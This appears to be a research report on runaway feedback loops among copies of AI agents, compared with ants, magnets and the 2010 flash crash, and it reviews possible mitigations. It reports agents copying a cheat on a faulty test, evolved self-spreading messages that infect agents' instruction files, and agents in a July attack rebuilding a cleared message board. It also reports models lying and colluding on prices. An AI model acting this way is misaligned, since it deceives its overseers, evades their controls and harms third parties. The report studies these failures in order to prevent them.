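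Errors shared across model families undo most of the benefit of mixing them. By the formula for equivalent independent judges, with correlations measured for models that handle images and text, five models from one family are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and five from different families are worth about 1.6.

Mixing different models may slow these loops. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), mixed groups converged more slowly than uniform ones. However, when a central agent heard from one branch running its own model and another running a different model, it agreed more often with the branch running its own. Accuracy was highest in groups with a majority of GPT-4o agents, so adding other models for variety can make a group less accurate.

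Adding a model that doesn't have the weakness in question is more promising. If a bad behaviour has a gain of g, and a share s of the agents never copy it, the gain falls to g(1 − s). It drops below 1 when

s > 1 − 1/g.

Replacing about 29 per cent of the agents that were free to cheat would be enough to damp the loop at the gain of 1.4 measured in Vaid's networks. The gain of 12 estimated for teams of 16 would require replacing 92 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in Vaid's tests, but it may not resist other bad behaviours.

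### Checks from outside the group

A group's own checks can fail along with its members. Hu and colleagues found that cheats can survive when a system chooses among several candidate answers. Vaid recommends that a system mark code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The hidden tests would need careful design, because a program can give the wrong answer that one faulty test requires and be correct on every other input. Only a hidden test with the same input and the right answer would catch it. The larger benefit might be that honest code would finally pass, giving agents examples of accepted work that wasn't cheating.

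An outside check can also cause a loop if it is wrong, as the automatic acceptance label did in Vaid's experiments. Secrecy can also do harm, because agents' belief in a further, hidden check helped drive the July attack on Hugging Face. Hidden tests therefore need strong protection, and agents need a way to report honestly that they can't complete a task.

### Warnings that spread

In Vaid's experiments, warnings from honest agents worked well before a cheat had approval and poorly afterwards. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind Viruses* that warnings had a much stronger effect against messages that told agents to adopt a goal or carry out an action and then pass the message on. They had a language model write these messages and improve them over several generations.

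In one test, pairs of agents talked, then lost their contexts and kept only their files. Each agent could edit the file that held its basic instructions. Agents that carried one of the action messages in this file passed it on 55 per cent of the time, so an agent that met two others would infect 1.1 on average. Adding a short warning to the instructions, which told agents to refuse any request that they both do something and pass the request on, stopped the spread almost completely. The researchers then evolved more than 150 messages against warned copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond the first agent. Warned agents also often persuaded infected ones to clean up their instructions.

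The result probably carries over to other messages that openly ask agents to copy them, since the warning describes what such messages need in order to spread. It may not carry over to most loops among copies, because a download count, a cheat marked as accepted or an exchange of goodbyes contains no instruction to pass anything on. Vaid's agents often cheated despite an explicit rule against it.

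The tests were also short, and the researchers tried to defeat the warning with only one model. They caution that infected agents could reinfect the rest unless someone resets most of them at once.

Evidence from deployed agents is mixed. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and found several attempts to start a self-spreading message but no clear success. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) estimated that mentions of tools spread between communities of agents with a gain above 1. The two findings are compatible because mentioning a tool is easier than adopting a new goal.

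A correction can also spread from agent to agent. According to *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026), which studied agents that infect each other with harmful images, a shared cure will win if it passes between agents faster than the infection does. The drawback is that the cured agents all keep retrieving the same cure, which makes them more alike.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing resources, and says the forum's success would depend on the agents' motives and instructions. A forum could also help agents agree on something harmful. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

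### Resistance to bad influence can block good correction

A copy that ignores its peers can't spread their mistakes, but it also can't learn from their right answers. In *Conformity Mitigations*, Zafar Hussain and Kristoffer Nielbo measured both effects in 23 open models. Resistance is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers all give the same wrong one, and receptivity is how often it gives up a wrong answer when its peers all give the right one.

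The table shows how several instructions changed these rates on general-knowledge questions, in percentage points.

| Instruction | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate, which adds a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Change your answer only for a reason you can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reflection, the strongest earlier method | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Reason first, on subjects that rely on recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |
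| Reason first, on subjects where the answer can be worked out | +7.2 | +9.6 |

Among the five methods that required an immediate answer, more resistance meant less receptivity, and the results fell close to a single line. The researchers designed the second instruction in the table to avoid this trade-off, but it failed. Their explanation is that a confident wrong peer looks the same as a confident right one, so an instruction can only make a model trust its peers more or less overall. Reasoning helped when it gave the model evidence of its own.

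Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the group is wrong. Suppose that a copy disagrees with a unanimous group and one of them is right. Reflection gains 7.9 points when the copy is right and loses 15.3 when the group is, so it pays only if the copy is right in at least

15.3 / (15.3 + 7.9) ≈ 66 per cent

of such disagreements. A healthy group is usually right when all its other members agree, so there Reflection would mostly do harm. In a group that has locked in on an error, it would help. The difficulty is that the copy can't easily tell which kind of group it is in.

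In one of two Anthropic experiments on this problem, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle have identified the liar from contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy stayed near 85 per cent for Mythos 5 but fell to about 62 per cent for the Sonnet models.

In the other experiment, groups of four had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Members either didn't mention their decisive fact or didn't press it once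 the others had agreed.

Anthropic concludes that simply making agents more or less trusting would fix one failure and worsen the other. Yet Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so a capable model can apparently avoid some of the trade-off. Agents in both experiments had facts to compare, whereas Hussain and Nielbo's models saw only an answer their peers agreed on. Giving agents reasons they can check may therefore help more than telling them to be sceptical.

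Agents already trust some sources more than others. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that made estimates for a company audit. When the company's finance chief pushed for management's figure, agents running on GPT-6, Opus and Sonnet models never lowered their estimates. But a challenge from a peer with no stake in the result changed at least some estimates in 11 of the 12 settings. The agents discounted a source with an obvious interest, which an honest copy repeating an error does not have.

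*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that stronger models give up their moral positions much less often under unanimous opposition. It also found that models resist claims far from their own view, and warns that this can make them dismiss a legitimate correction. A developer who measures only how well agents resist pressure would count that dismissal as an improvement.

Reasoning can have the same drawback. Mansuri and colleagues found that discussion helped models more when their reasoning was switched off. Models that reasoned were more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private, and mainly shared evidence for the answer they had already chosen. This seems to contradict Hussain and Nielbo, but the tasks differed. Reasoning gave a model independent evidence when the model could work out the answer alone, but in Mansuri's tasks the evidence was spread across the group, so most members needed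 to hear from the others first.

### What researchers have tested on agents

Some of these methods come from experiments with interacting agents, while others come from engineering or biology and have little direct evidence that they work in groups of language models.

| Method | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Hiding others' choices | Interacting agents |
| Honest discussion after a first answer | Interacting agents |
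| Mixing models | Interacting agents, with little benefit |
| Warnings | Interacting agents, for cheating and self-copying messages |
| Auditing or removing memory | Agents that inherit earlier agents' memory |
| Instructions to resist peers | Single models with scripted peers |
| Random delays | Engineering, plus small tests of random numbers in prompts |
| Back-off, caps and spending limits | Engineering |
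| Expiring traces | Ant trails |
| Hidden tests and rule-making forums | Proposals based on experiments with agents |

The engineering methods are probably the safest to borrow, because a service can refuse a request no matter why the agent sent it. But engineers usually design such limits for programs that don't try to get around them, whereas agents in July built a new message board soon after OpenAI cleared the old one. A test of caps or spending limits should therefore give agents a strong reason to evade them and check whether the group succeeds.

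## How far does the comparison with biology hold?

The comparison with biology is a good reason to expect self-reinforcing traps among copies of a model, but it gives no estimate of how often they will occur. It also puts too much weight on sameness, because people and unlike trading programs get into similar loops. The argument runs:

- If the members of a group follow the same simple rule and reinforce a shared signal, they can trap the whole group.
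- Copies of a model share their rule more exactly than ants do.
- Copies now read each other's traces.
- So similar traps should occur among copies.

Ant mills and locked-in trails show that such traps are possible, but most ant trails never become traps because the loop gain stays below 1 or something outside the loop corrects the ants. The same goes for copies of a model. The thousand agents that Martin and colleagues ran shared a database and still finished their proof. Ants on a closed trail have no equivalent of a proof checker, which accepts or rejects a step regardless of how many agents have relied on it.

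### Are copies really more alike than ants?

Two copies of a model have identical weights, whereas two ants from one colony differ in their genes and histories. A model can respond to a simple situation in a simple way, as the tanh rule of De Marzo and colleagues shows. This is a reply to the objection that a model's rule is nothing like an ant's because it involves billions of weights and can respond to almost any text.

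El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, found much the same in a more complex setting. They ran 9,600 groups, typically of 32 agents, in which each agent had its own persona or area of expertise and exchanged written reasons with others for eight rounds. A fairly simple model of social pressure still predicted the agents' opinions better than standard methods did, including on questions it had not been fitted to, which suggests that complexity alone doesn't protect a group.

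Different contexts are a more serious objection, because they can make copies diverge. The tanh rule gives an idea of how much variation a group would need. Suppose half the copies have contexts that favour option A by an amount a, and the other half have contexts that favour B by the same amount. The majority then changes according to

new m = ½[tanh β(m + a) + tanh β(m − a)].

When β = 2 and a = 0.2, each copy's context can cancel a majority of 60 to 40, but the group can still lock in with 97 per cent on one side. Raising a to 0.5 lets each context cancel a majority of 75 to 25, and the group then returns to an even split from any starting point. To prevent lock-in, contexts therefore have to differ a lot in ways that affect the choice. A shared record reduces these differences by putting the same text into every copy's context.

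### Do copies follow traces as ants do?

In Vaid's experiments, the trace left in the shared record affected cheating far more than the presence of other agents did. In teams of 256 with an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated, but most did once the record held an accepted cheat. Agents also copied a cheat more often when the record presented it as a teammate's work (84 of 84) than when it presented the same code as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84).

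An ant's scent trail carries very little information, while a message from one copy of a model to another can contain an argument, a test result or a warning. Copies can therefore correct each other in ways that ants can't. Whether they do depends on what they write and whether the others can check it.

### Can a model talk itself out of a loop?

Unlike ants in a mill, language models can describe the loop they are in, and sometimes they leave it. The copies that fought over one program called truces after working out that the others had conflicting instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 reported Vaid's faulty test instead of copying the cheat.

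But a copy can describe a loop and still stay in it. Copies of Claude Mythos Preview discussed at length their inability to finish a conversation, then kept talking. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the songs' popularity in all its reasoning logs and still herded. The difference may be that the fighting copies learned what the others had been told to do, whereas the copies saying goodbye had only each other's goodbyes to read. If so, describing the loop helps mainly when it leads a copy to look for information from outside it.

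### Colonies evolved, and models were trained

Natural selection has acted on whole ant colonies for millions of years. A colony that lost too many workers in mills would have left fewer descendants, so the rules that ants still follow usually include something that limits feedback, such as scent that evaporates. Developers have mostly trained models one at a time, which does little to remove habits that work well when a model acts alone but badly in a group. This difference makes traps among copies more likely.

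Developers have begun to train agents in teams, which could dampen runaway feedback loops or make them worse. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks, played an important role in making them defer to other agents. Deference is useful when the instructions are good, but it strengthens the feedback loop when they aren't.

Training can also change group behaviour much faster than evolution does. Anderson reports that Claude models lied and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic blamed training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. Still, developers have to notice a group failure before they can train against it.

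Anderson also suggests that selection could act on rogue groups themselves, since any process that shuts down some of them will leave the most persistent. For this to resemble natural selection, the survivors would have to pass something on to later groups, perhaps through files or training data. The message board rebuilt in July shows persistence, but it isn't enough evidence to establish inheritance.

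### People herd too

People differ from one another far more than copies of a model do, but they still get caught in cascades. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which early choices influenced which side groups of political partisans took on policy issues, so the sides switched from one trial to the next. In another study they cite, a single arbitrary positive rating was enough to start herding. These results suggest that the cascades come from how individuals interact.

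One reply is that sameness makes loops worse even if loops can start without it. In the song experiments, people corrected themselves more often than models did, though on a different task. But with sorted lists, three of the reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people, even though each group of models consisted entirely of copies.

The objection is therefore mostly right. Sameness better explains why copies make the same first mistake than why a mistake grows. De Nobili found that identical agents on a grid can agree while hardly influencing each other. A fair test would compare groups of copies with mixed groups whose members react to each other as strongly as the copies do.

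### A tribe

Michael Morris, who studies how groups form norms, argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026) that the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face acted as a tribe, and that a swarm of insects is the wrong comparison. Members of a tribe react to their neighbours, as members of a swarm do, but they also imitate their peers' customs, look up to those with prestige and maintain institutions that outlast any one member.

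This predicts division of labour, personal sacrifice and customs that survive when members leave. An ant mill involves none of these, although ant colonies divide their work and some workers die defending the nest. Some evidence fits the prediction. The July agents invented commands such as HOLD and VETO, and introduced identity badges after impostors faked messages. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a sprawling hierarchy with a boss that assigned jobs. *Is A.I. Above the Law?* (Lepore, 2026) quotes one agent's reasoning, "We should obey collective."

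Agents with identical prompts also divided the work in Anthropic's search for security flaws, where they came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. But when Anthropic had groups of agents build a game, giving them set roles or a chief executive made little difference.

The evidence for loyalty is weaker, because most agents seem to have joined the attack for the sake of their own scores. Morris says the tribal behaviour emerged spontaneously, but these agents had learned from human writing, which is full of teams and chains of command, and OpenAI had been training agents to work together. They may have copied familiar forms of organisation without any tribal attachment.

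The newsletter Contraptions describes a wider dispute over whether the incident was an early machine civilisation or an ordinary security failure involving poorly isolated software and exposed credentials. The security failure explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them chose the same target.

A related comparison comes from the philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the idea that firms and states are agents with goals of their own. *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026) discusses whether this idea also applies to groups of AI agents. If it does, a group could keep pursuing a goal after all its original members had gone.

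### A harbour without a harbourmaster

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on are the only ones to come home with a catch. Bariach and Law then ask how many boats will turn back next time.

Unlike the circling ants, the ten boats gain by ignoring the warning. If the harbour comparison holds, a group of agents can reach a bad outcome without any of them being mistaken, because those that show restraint lose out. Better-behaved agents also won't solve the problem if they keep losing to the rest. Bariach and Law want developers to put as much effort into the conditions under which agents interact as into the agents themselves. Anthropic similarly notes that agents have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to.

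Bariach and Law draw on Thomas Hobbes, who thought people needed a sovereign to keep the peace. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) prefers several institutions with different powers, modelled on markets.

The harbour comparison fits agents from competing companies better than copies of one model, which often have a single owner that can set rules for all of them. But it does fit Vaid's faulty test, where the honest agents got nothing.

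### A magnet

Each atom in an iron magnet behaves like a tiny magnet that tends to line up with the others, while heat disturbs the alignment. De Marzo and colleagues point out that their tanh rule is the same as a standard equation for magnets, the Curie–Weiss model. The pull of the majority, β, corresponds to the inverse of temperature, and a model's own leaning, h, corresponds to an outside magnetic field. A group can stay tipped after its stubborn agents leave, as iron can stay magnetised after the field is removed.

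Physicists also study magnets in which some pairs of atoms tend to point in opposite directions. El and colleagues borrowed this idea by labelling some of each agent's contacts as friendly and others as unfriendly. Such a model predicts lasting division into hostile camps, which the comparison with an ant trail does not. The groups of agents sometimes split, but friendly ties had more influence than unfriendly ones, so agreement was more likely.

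Simple models of magnets and ants both leave out the content of an opinion. In El's groups, agents with the correct answer to a mathematics problem had more influence than agents with a wrong one, and wrong majorities switched to the correct answer more often than correct majorities switched to a wrong one. In two of the four AI models tested, as many as 11 to 12 per cent of groups weakened or overturned a clear initial majority. On political statements, which have no answer to check, groups often drifted towards the political right. So the magnet comparison seems most reliable where copies can't check who is correct.

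### The flash crash

The 2010 flash crash is the closest comparison in one respect, because software was reacting to software. According to Daly's *The Telltale Trade*, regulators traced it to the asset manager Waddell & Reed, which used a simple program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index in about 20 minutes. The program based its selling pace on trading volume.

The price of E-Mini futures fell by about 3 per cent between 2:41 and 2:44 pm, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. High-frequency traders then began passing the same contracts quickly back and forth, which regulators called a "hot potato" effect. This raised trading volume without adding lasting buyers.

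A small calculation shows why that is dangerous. Suppose a program sells a fraction f of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. If other traders resell each contract r times within a minute, one sale adds 1 + r trades to the volume, and the program responds with

f(1 + r)

further sales. This is the loop gain. If f is 10 per cent, the gain passes 1 once traders resell each contract more than nine times. Volume misleads the program much as scent misleads ants, because both measure traffic and not whether the destination is any good.

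Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that the regulators' findings about the crash did not convince everyone involved in trading. If the findings are broadly right, the crash suggests that programs with different owners and aims can form a loop, so using a mix of models may not prevent one.

The flash crash of May 2010 also suggests that some loops reverse quickly. About 8,000 shares and funds lost as much as 15 per cent within minutes and rebounded soon afterwards, whereas an ant colony can keep following a poor trail. New rules then required a five-minute halt in any stock whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). A similar pause could help copies that have overloaded a server, but it would do little for copies that have settled on a bad opinion, because they would see the same list of opinions when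 they resumed.

### Matching the mechanisms

In the table, a strong match has the same kind of loop or brake as the biological case, with support from a controlled experiment. A partial match differs in some important way, and a weak match rests on a loose resemblance or a single incident.

| Biological mechanism | Closest observed AI case | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Early traffic locks ants on to one branch | Early recommendations shape later ones in the song experiment | Strong |
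| Ants in a mill get no information from outside it | Two copies keep saying goodbye to each other | Partial: the copies had no task to return to |
| Bees with the same threshold overshoot | Copies that see request counts swing between two servers | Strong |
| Crowded locusts seek more company | The July message board attracts more agents as it grows | Partial: OpenAI was also launching more agents |
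| A drug activates T cells through a molecule they share | One notice sends nearly all copies to the same server | Partial: no chain reaction followed |
| Regulatory T cells multiply as the immune response grows | None | None |
| Scent evaporates | Records show only the previous round's code | Weak: cheating still grew on one problem |
| Ants turn back on a poor branch | Fighting copies work out the conflict and stop | Partial: a truce needed all three copies |
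| Ants mark an empty branch "no entry" | Honest agents warn others about a faulty test | Strong before a cheat is accepted, weak afterwards |
| Bees' stop signals interrupt dances for a rival site | One agent vetoes another's plan in July | Weak: a single incident |
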